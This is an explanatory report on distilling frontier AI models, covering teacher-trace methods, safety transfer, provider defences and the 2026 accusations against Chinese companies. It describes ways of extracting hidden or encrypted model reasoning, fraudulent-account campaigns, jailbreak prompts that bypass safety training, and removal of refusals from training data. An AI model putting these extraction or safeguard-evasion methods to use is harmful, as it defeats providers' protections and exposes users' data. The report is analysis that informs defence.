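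*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes training on a frontier model's worked solutions as a dominant low-cost way to give smaller models specialised skills. The word "distillation" now often just means generating training data with a better model.

### What developers use the teacher for

The most valuable output is often a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A developer collects hard questions, asks the teacher model to solve them step by step, discards poor results and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. A trace can give the student thousands of tokens showing how to solve a problem, including checks and corrections, whereas the answer alone might be a single number.

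A teacher can also act as a grader in reinforcement learning. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but it can't easily judge an essay. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical paper on DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, describes using the company's own V3 model to compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek asked V3 about each pair four times, randomly switching the order of the answers. It kept the clear preferences and trained a separate scoring model on 66,000 pairs. A developer could use a US model as the judge in the same way.

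The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, describes two variations. A developer can ask the teacher to explain its grading in full, which reveals the criteria as well as the score. Or the developer can train a separate model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for answers that this model can't distinguish from the teacher's.

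To train agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, developers record the teacher model's whole sessions. Each recording contains the instructions, every command the teacher issued and every result that came back. Developers then train the student to produce the commands. Coding suits this method especially well because developers can keep only the sessions in which the finished program passed its tests.

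Much of the remaining work is clerical. For *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite solutions in a standard format and translate training examples into Chinese. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark answers and sort questions by subject. These jobs pass on less of the stronger model's skill, but they save a lot of human labour.

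### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT looked better than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the best models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on a broad set of conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without this fine-tuning also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily fine-tuned model.

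Copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Training the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised its score from 20 to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from improving the underlying model than from collecting more conversations.

Later experiments started with stronger student models and trained them on reasoning. The table gives their scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points.

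| Study | Student | Teacher | Examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | OpenAI o1-mini | Tens of thousands | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

The first study, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, attracted attention because its student model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by one question, with 13 correct answers to 12. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) also points out that the student's actual teacher was o1-mini, which answered 21 correctly.

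The same team also tested whether the training helped outside mathematics. They chose about 5,000 of the o1 answers, added Chinese translations to make 10,750 examples, and fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on them. Experts' ratings of its answers to general questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. As in 2023, the model learned a way of answering but no new facts. Its accuracy on one Chinese factual test fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, partly because it wrote out imaginary web searches and invented the results.

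The s1 study shows how few examples this can take. The researchers collected Gemini's solutions to 59,029 questions and cut them down to 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, and raised the student's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, so the student must have gained more from the method than from the answers. Training on a random 1,000 gave AIME scores about 30% worse, and training on the full set was hardly better than training on the chosen 1,000. The seven chip-hours don't include generating all 59,029 solutions or testing the questions on two other models.

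The researchers then made the student model keep working by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised its score to 56.7%, one question short of its teacher's, and they presented the result as evidence that accuracy rises with thinking time. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that this pattern came mainly from cutting answers short at the low end of thinking time, and that it also appears in models trained without distillation. This weakens the claim about thinking time but doesn't affect the earlier gain from 26.7% to 50.0%.

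DeepSeek tried both reinforcement learning and distillation on the same 32-billion-parameter model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought the model to 47.0% on AIME, while distillation from R1 brought it to 72.6%. The distilled model benefited from the search for good methods already done in developing R1. An earlier version of R1 produced 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. A small model working alone finds good methods less often, and DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on its smaller models without success.

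Stronger student models probably explain much of the difference between 2023 and 2025. A thousand examples can get a model to use the mathematics it learned in pretraining, but they are too few to teach it the subject. DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, so it had the model's complete reasoning. US companies usually hide their models' complete reasoning from customers.

### How far the gains carry over

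More recent work suggests that distilled skills can extend well beyond the training questions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tests on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and the teacher guides it token by token. Training on English maths problems also improved the students' results on Chinese problems and on longer problems made by combining several into one.

The same study found that a stronger teacher didn't necessarily produce a stronger student. Teachers from the same model family as the student worked much better than those from other families. A Chinese developer might therefore get better results by training a student on outputs from its own largest model than on those from a better American one. However, the students in the study had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large models.

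*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of distillation during pretraining, suggests that even a weak teacher can improve a student's general ability. A teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters made the student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.6% better on other text and 0.7% better on practical tests.

Distilled students may also copy less of their training text word for word. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that they memorised less than ordinarily fine-tuned models and predicted unseen text better. But those students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In earlier machine translation work described in the paper, students trained on the teacher's text typically inherited its memorisation, so developers who can buy only text may not get the same benefit.

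### What distillation can't replace

A developer who distils a model through an API gets only the behaviour that the developer's prompts bring out, and has to train a separate set of parameters to reproduce it. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's own parameters, which for a leading model fill a file of several terabytes. A thief who took that file would have all the model's abilities at once.

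Distillation also doesn't replace pretraining. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, they contained 8 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion, about 1,850 times as many. Buying that much text at an assumed $10 per million tokens would cost $148 million, and the developer would still need all the computing power to train on it.

Distillation saves computing power mostly later in training, when the student model can skip many of the failed attempts that reinforcement learning requires. The developer still needs chips for pretraining, experiments and serving customers. Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She says public information doesn't show how large the benefit is.

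### Whether the teacher's level is a ceiling

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. This is roughly right for a student model that copies everything the teacher writes, including its mistakes, and then gets no further training. Even then, *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports students that slightly exceeded their teachers on some tasks.

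A developer can do better by choosing which answers to copy. Suppose the teacher solves a certain problem 20% of the time. The chance of at least one correct solution in 16 attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 97\%$$

A developer that can check the teacher's answers can train the student only on the correct ones. The student may then solve similar problems more reliably than the teacher. DeepSeek-R1's AIME results show how much room there is to improve on a single attempt. It scored 79.8% with one attempt per question and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many answers. With 64 attempts, it answered 90.0% of the questions correctly at least once.

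Reinforcement learning can improve the student model further because it rewards the model for solving a task, whether or not another model has solved it before. It raised the first version of R1's score on the AIME math exam from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions to copy. DeepSeek didn't use it on the distilled models but expected it could improve them substantially.

A model trained only by imitation is therefore limited by its teacher, but a developer with enough chips can train it past that limit. This is easiest in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. In writing or open-ended research, where the teacher may also be the best available judge, the student is likely to stay closer to the teacher's level. Developers who rely on distillation also stay behind US companies, because they have to wait for a model to be released before they can distil it.

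### Whether safety training carries over

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models trained on ChatGPT's conversations became less toxic because they copied its refusals. After Huang's team trained a model on mathematics alone, its average safety score fell from 94.3% to 93.0%. Its score on one of the three tests fell from 92.0% to 86.5%, but rose slightly on another.

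The result depends largely on what the developer asks the teacher model for. Conversations that include refusals can teach a student model to refuse, but coding sessions contain few refusals. A developer can also delete the refusals, or add its own safety training, as DeepSeek did for R1 with 106,000 prompts. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that distillation can change a model's social biases without affecting its scores on standard tests, so a developer might not notice the change.

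Distillation can't transfer safeguards that aren't part of the teacher model, such as the separate programs that providers often run to screen prompts and answers. In DeepSeek's tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time by itself and 4.3% of the time with an outside filter. With the filter, it also rejected 87.3% of the prompts. Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter, and a student trained on its answers wouldn't acquire one either.

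### How providers detect and blunt distillation

Providers look for accounts that behave unlike normal customers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly advised AI companies on distillation. According to Executive Gov, they told companies to watch for unusual accounts, heavy use on cheap subscriptions and business-scale volumes of queries. They also recommended that companies share information with each other, since a developer can spread its requests across several providers.

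Distillation is hard to detect because legitimate customers do similar things. Businesses use models to grade answers and generate data, and researchers ask for thousands of step-by-step solutions. Even an accurate detector can make many mistakes when distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are distilling its model. A detector that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 990 distillers but also flag about 10,000 innocent customers, so more than 90% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. If the provider blocks them all, it loses business, and if it checks each one by hand, the distillers have more time to collect data.

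Many providers show customers only a summary of how the model reached its answer. This withholds the most useful training data without requiring the provider to identify anyone, but it also makes answers harder for honest customers to check. Developers have found partial ways around it. The Shanghai team prompted o1-mini to expand its summaries into longer solutions, which may differ from the hidden reasoning but were good enough to train on.

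Providers can also alter the text so that it remains useful to a reader but makes poor training data. One early method changes how the teacher chooses its words. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* found that the reasoning can then contain broken sentences and a mixture of languages, even when the final answer is correct. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, 2026) instead removes sentences that strongly influence the model's answer but repeat information a reader can find elsewhere in the text. This consistently made the reasoning less useful for training student models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters.

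Asking the teacher model to write obscurely doesn't work. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), doing so left student models' accuracy within 3% of their accuracy with normal solutions. Rewriting the solutions in a separate step lowered accuracy much more, even for students that were already fairly capable. All of these students were tiny compared with leading Chinese laboratories' models, and those laboratories can compare solutions from several teachers and discard suspicious ones.

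False positives do more harm when a provider alters outputs than when it blocks accounts, because a legitimate customer who doesn't notice the worse reasoning won't know to complain and may build it into a product. Providers could limit the harm by altering outputs only for the accounts they suspect most strongly, though that would let more distillation through.

These defences do little about text that has already left the provider, which a developer can train on without opening an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to stop than collecting them directly. The original traffic may come from ordinary users, so there is nothing unusual to detect. Gudibande's team got about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations from a website where people had shared them. DeepSeek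 says that the web pages it used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it didn't include them deliberately.

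## The accusations that Chinese companies distilled US models

Between February and September 2026, US AI developers and government agencies accused eight Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of US models without permission. The developers have detailed records of the requests their models answered. But they have published much less about how they linked those requests to particular companies, and almost nothing that would let an outsider measure how much the Chinese models gained.

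### The first accusations

OpenAI set out its complaint against DeepSeek on 12 February, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' China committee. It said the company was persistently trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Just Security reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

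The same month, Google complained that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, so its complaint is weaker evidence about China in particular.

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers and respond to politically sensitive questions in ways that Chinese censors would allow. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

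In a White House memo of 23 April, NSTM-4, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS (2026). He argued that distilled models could seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. But he acknowledged that they don't reproduce the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

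In July Kratsios made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models on a large scale and had obtained banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs to train its new model, Kimi K3. By then Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude, according to CyberScoop.

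US officials say that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot was showing K3 at a Shanghai conference by 18 July. That leaves less than six weeks, so Fable's answers could have helped only in the last stages of K3's training.

### The joint advisory of 8 September

The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA then published the US government's most detailed account in a joint advisory. They named six companies and said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The table combines details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

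| Company | US models allegedly distilled | Chinese models said to benefit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | V3, R1 | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT and Gemini | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Since mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | M2 | – |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 | Step 4 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
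| Z.AI (Zhipu) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Models not named | By mid-2026 |

The models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled include Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. These all came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1. The list also includes several versions of GPT-4, some of which were available early enough to help with the original versions.

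The agencies call DeepSeek's best-known number, the $5.6 million training cost of V3, "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. DeepSeek got the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said at the time that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

The agencies are right that the figure is incomplete, but buying the data would probably have added little to it. At $10 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 560 billion tokens to double the cost. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, that is 280 million exchanges, about 17 times as many as Anthropic reported in February for all three companies. If DeepSeek did distil US models for V3, it saved more by not having to develop a model capable of writing those answers.

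The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered or organised them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. Officials could have learned of the practice from Chinese research papers or American complaints without taking part in it.

The advisory also isn't wholly independent of the companies' accusations. Its account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches Anthropic's, and it cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may have confirmed these details with their own intelligence, but they haven't published evidence that they did.

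### Anthropic's seven cases and OpenAI's

In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the US agencies hadn't named. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them. The table also includes Anthropic's February figures and OpenAI's 30 September accusation against Moonshot.

| Company | Accuser and date | Target | Exchanges | Accounts | Period |
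|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Claude | Over 150,000 | – | – |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February | Claude | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | – |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Claude | Over 13 million | – | – |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September | Mostly Claude Opus | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | May–July 2026 |
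| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September | Claude Opus | Over 12.1 million | – | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Anthropic, September | Mostly Claude Opus | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one campaign | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | Claude | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Moonshot and possibly others | OpenAI, September | OpenAI reasoning models | 16,000 prompts in two days | 15,000 users by 28 July | July 2026 |

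Alibaba's alleged campaign is by far the largest. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and then turned the results into training data for its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly sending some of its customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's replies as Kimi's, and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That is an average of fewer than six requests a day per account, so monitoring only for heavy use would have missed them.

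DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. This would be an expensive way to serve customers paying DeepSeek's low prices, unless access to Claude was very cheap or the exchanges were valuable as training data. Real customers' requests are useful for training because they cover problems a developer might not think to invent. Anthropic counted about 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July as in its whole February disclosure. The relayed requests may account for much of the increase, and better detection for some of it.

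Xiaomi is accused of replaying its customers' conversations to Claude afterwards, rather than showing the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect those conversations, because most of the replaying began as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but an ordinary free trial would also have left Xiaomi with many conversations to reuse.

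Zhipu used Claude partly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it also allegedly distilled another US company's best model on hacking challenges and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried Fable but gave up because of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that GLM-5.3 rivals Anthropic's own restricted Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its latest Mythos models, so if the warning is right, Zhipu reached that level without copying them.

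OpenAI's case involves far fewer requests. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company first noticed the activity on 1 July and stopped it on 28 July. The people behind it got the model to reproduce its encrypted reasoning as ordinary text in a separate conversation. OpenAI said individuals working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it wasn't clear whether all the activity was connected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used much the same method on Claude.

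### From exchanges to training data

These counts are easier to judge as amounts of text. Exchanges vary greatly in length, but at an assumed average of 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's come to

$$151{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \approx 302 \text{ billion tokens}$$

That is about 1% of a 30-trillion-token pretraining set, too little to replace pretraining but a very large amount for fine-tuning. Even if Alibaba kept only one exchange in 20, it would have about 7.5 million examples, more than nine times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

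At $10 per million tokens, 302 billion tokens would cost about $3 million, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily afford. The main obstacle is access, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

The exchange totals are a better measure of how much the companies used Claude than of how much data they obtained, because not every exchange becomes a training example. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their own software for training models, and Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges it made in ten days of June to clean up earlier results. A single coding task can also take dozens of exchanges.

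The 16,000 prompts that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July contain only about 32 million tokens by the same assumption, but even a few thousand good reasoning traces could be valuable. In the s1 paper, training on 1,000 well-chosen solutions greatly improved a model's mathematics.

### Transfer stations

Most of the alleged traffic went through transfer stations, grey-market resellers in China that relay requests to US models and hide who sent them. They have many ordinary customers, such as programmers who can't buy Claude legally. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies say these services charge a fraction of the official price and get round Chinese restrictions as well as American ones.

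Anthropic says the operators open accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use access keys stolen from legitimate businesses. In February it described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When a provider bans one account, the operator replaces it with another.

Some transfer stations also save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime allegedly bought such transcripts from data vendors to train its own models. MiniMax is accused of using a shell company to set up its own transfer station, which offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations. The absence of Chinese models makes that plausible, although a reseller might also leave them out because customers in China can get them elsewhere.

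### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that somebody ran these campaigns is strong. A provider can see the requests its model receives, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for thousands of coordinated accounts to send variations of a prompt designed to expose hidden reasoning. In August, outside researchers also reported to OpenAI a weakness like the one used in the July campaign, which suggests that the method works.

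It is harder to judge who was behind them. Anthropic said in February that it relied on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on information from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such evidence could be conclusive, but Anthropic hasn't published it. Its September report lists web domains and an IP address for a network of fake dating apps, but gives no similar details for distillation. OpenAI hasn't published technical evidence against Moonshot either, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Secrecy is legitimate insofar as the details could help distillers avoid detection, but both companies also have a commercial interest in discrediting cheaper competitors.

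Shared transfer stations make the count for each company less certain. Anthropic found that some accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so its total might be right even if it attributed some exchanges to the wrong company.

Outsiders know even less about what happened to the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows. Its evidence may come from the companies' own work with Claude. SenseTime, for instance, allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Code and logs from that work could show what the engineers planned to do with the data.

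The case is weakest on how much distillation improved the Chinese models. In February Anthropic argued that Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the Chinese companies could do for their own models. Anthropic says its research found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can produce significant gains, but an experiment on another model can't show how much Kimi or Qwen gained. Several researchers criticised the accusations over Kimi K3 as lacking evidence, and some pointed to Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

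The relaying accusations may be the easiest for outsiders to check. Customers who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek may have saved the replies, and some companies that route requests between models may have logs. They could look for a sudden change in writing style or response time during the periods Anthropic describes.

### Chinese research papers and military use

Some of the best public evidence of distillation comes from Chinese researchers. The Reuters investigation *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) drew on more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, compiled part of the material, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence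 systems* (2026).

The review found that researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army were widely adopting distillation. Papers like these, and the documents behind Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, are in one respect better evidence than a provider's accusation, because the researchers publicly describe their own methods. But Reuters was looking for examples, so the papers can't show what share of military researchers use distillation. A paper or patent also doesn't show that the armed forces use the resulting system.

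Distillation suits military work because it can produce small, specialised models that run on local computers. Their users don't have to send sensitive questions to an American company or depend on it for access. Experts quoted in *媒体：中国军方利用美国AI模型训练国防系统* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, said such models inherit only part of the original's abilities. Chinese researchers are also studying how to stop opponents from using distillation to copy Chinese models.

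In September, Anthropic described a different kind of military link. A user probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army asked Kimi to look for abnormal behaviour in surveillance records about one person, taken from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. Moonshot allegedly passed the request to Claude, so an American company received the data. The user wasn't distilling anything and had no reason to know that Claude was involved. DeepSeek allegedly also relayed requests to Claude from police contractors in China and from someone handling Russian defence data.

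### Chinese replies and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused companies have said very little in public. None of the six that the US agencies named responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek said earlier that OpenAI's answers got into V3's pretraining data by accident. That might explain some resemblance between the models, but it doesn't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

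The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. On 27 July, after US threats of sanctions, the Commerce Ministry said the claims had no factual basis and accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The ministry also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the joint advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

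The ministry's comparison leaves out that DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone to train other models on its outputs. An American developer who does so therefore has permission that a Chinese developer using Claude through a false account lacks.

US companies are more vulnerable to the charge that they trained their models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors (Lichtenberg, 2026), and other AI developers face lawsuits from writers, artists and news organisations. The US companies object when competitors train on their models' answers, but they didn't get permission for much of the text they used to train those models.

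In the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, the judge ruled before the settlement that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. By similar reasoning, someone could consistently accept training on a rival's outputs and still object to getting them with stolen cards and false identities. That position would support many of the complaints about transfer stations, but not a general claim that competitors may never learn from a model's answers.

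American companies also use the models in question. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. In March 2026 the American coding software company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Qwen and Kimi do have skills distilled from Claude, some American businesses now get those skills free from Chinese companies.

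### What US law covers

No US law deals specifically with distillation, so a developer would have to use older laws that fit only parts of the practice.

The leading US providers' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove against a known customer. But the person who accepted the terms may be a reseller using a false name, and a company that bought transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted them. Even if a provider won in an American court, it could struggle to collect damages in China.

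**Trade secrets.** An answer that a provider sends to any paying customer is hard to call a secret, and federal law generally allows reverse engineering. The provider has a better argument for hidden reasoning, because it has taken steps to conceal that text. Misrepresentation is also an improper way to obtain a secret under the law, which could cover the use of false accounts. A court would have to decide whether using prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning is closer to deception or to reverse engineering.

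The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone doesn't go beyond their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The law is therefore hard to use against a paying customer who breaks the provider's rules on training, but much easier to use against someone with a stolen access key. Using stolen payment cards may also bring ordinary fraud charges.

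Copyright is probably the weakest claim. US copyright requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally has no owner who could sue over copying.

The customers whose conversations went to Claude may also have legal claims. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users in the conversations, and says that sending them to Claude probably breaks privacy laws as well as the Chinese companies' own terms. Many of the conversations came through services popular in Europe and the United States. Regulators there may find it easier to act against privacy violations than against distillation, at least when the companies have offices or assets in their countries.

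### Proposed sanctions and action so far

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, a day before the White House memo. The Next Web noted that the memo wasn't binding and announced no sanctions. The IAPS policy paper *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for further measures to link distillation to chip controls and hold the perpetrators accountable.

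Restricting chips would at least target something distillers need, because they still have to train and run their models. But many of the companies already face US restrictions. BIS put SenseTime on the Entity List in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic accuses both of distilling Claude after they were listed. A listing limits what American companies may export to them, but does little to stop them from using a reseller with a stolen card. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

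Financial sanctions would hurt more, especially for Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and business partners around the world. They would also hurt American investors and merchants, and perhaps companies that build on Qwen. Beijing could retaliate with its controls on rare earths, as it has in earlier disputes. People would also still have the model files they have already downloaded.

Another risk is that the government could punish a company using records it wouldn't disclose. The company would have trouble challenging a mistake, and other countries would have less reason to join in. A broad definition of distillation could also cover researchers who use a model's answers to test or improve another model. Sanctions aimed at stolen credentials, false accounts and the companies that knowingly pay for them would be easier to justify.

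By early December 2026 the US government hadn't announced sanctions on any company specifically for distillation. It had mainly issued warnings, shared intelligence and worked with developers on security. Government Executive (2026) reports that in June the president told the defence secretary and the NSA's director to help companies protect their models from theft and copying.

Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts they linked to distillation and tightened their checks on new accounts. OpenAI also fixed the flaw that exposed its encrypted reasoning, and Anthropic made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning by altering a conversation.

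The US agencies suggested that providers also give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. This would make it harder for distillers to notice that they had been caught, but customers flagged by mistake wouldn't notice that their answers were worse.

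## How much computing power China has and how far its models trail

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use AI computing power equal to about 3 million H100s, roughly 15% of the world total. A third of it was outside China, and more than half of the rest came from foreign chips. In 2026 their best models trailed the best American ones by one to eight months, depending on the test.

### Computing power in H100 equivalents

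To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100 equivalents:

$$\text{H100 equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{chip's peak 8-bit speed}}{\text{H100's peak 8-bit speed}}$$

Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed, so the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought count as about 224,000 H100s. This conversion, like TPP, ignores memory, so it understates the H20's value for inference.

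The table uses estimates from ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), except for the figures on smuggled chips, which come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). All figures are in thousands of H100 equivalents and run to about the end of 2025.

| Source | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
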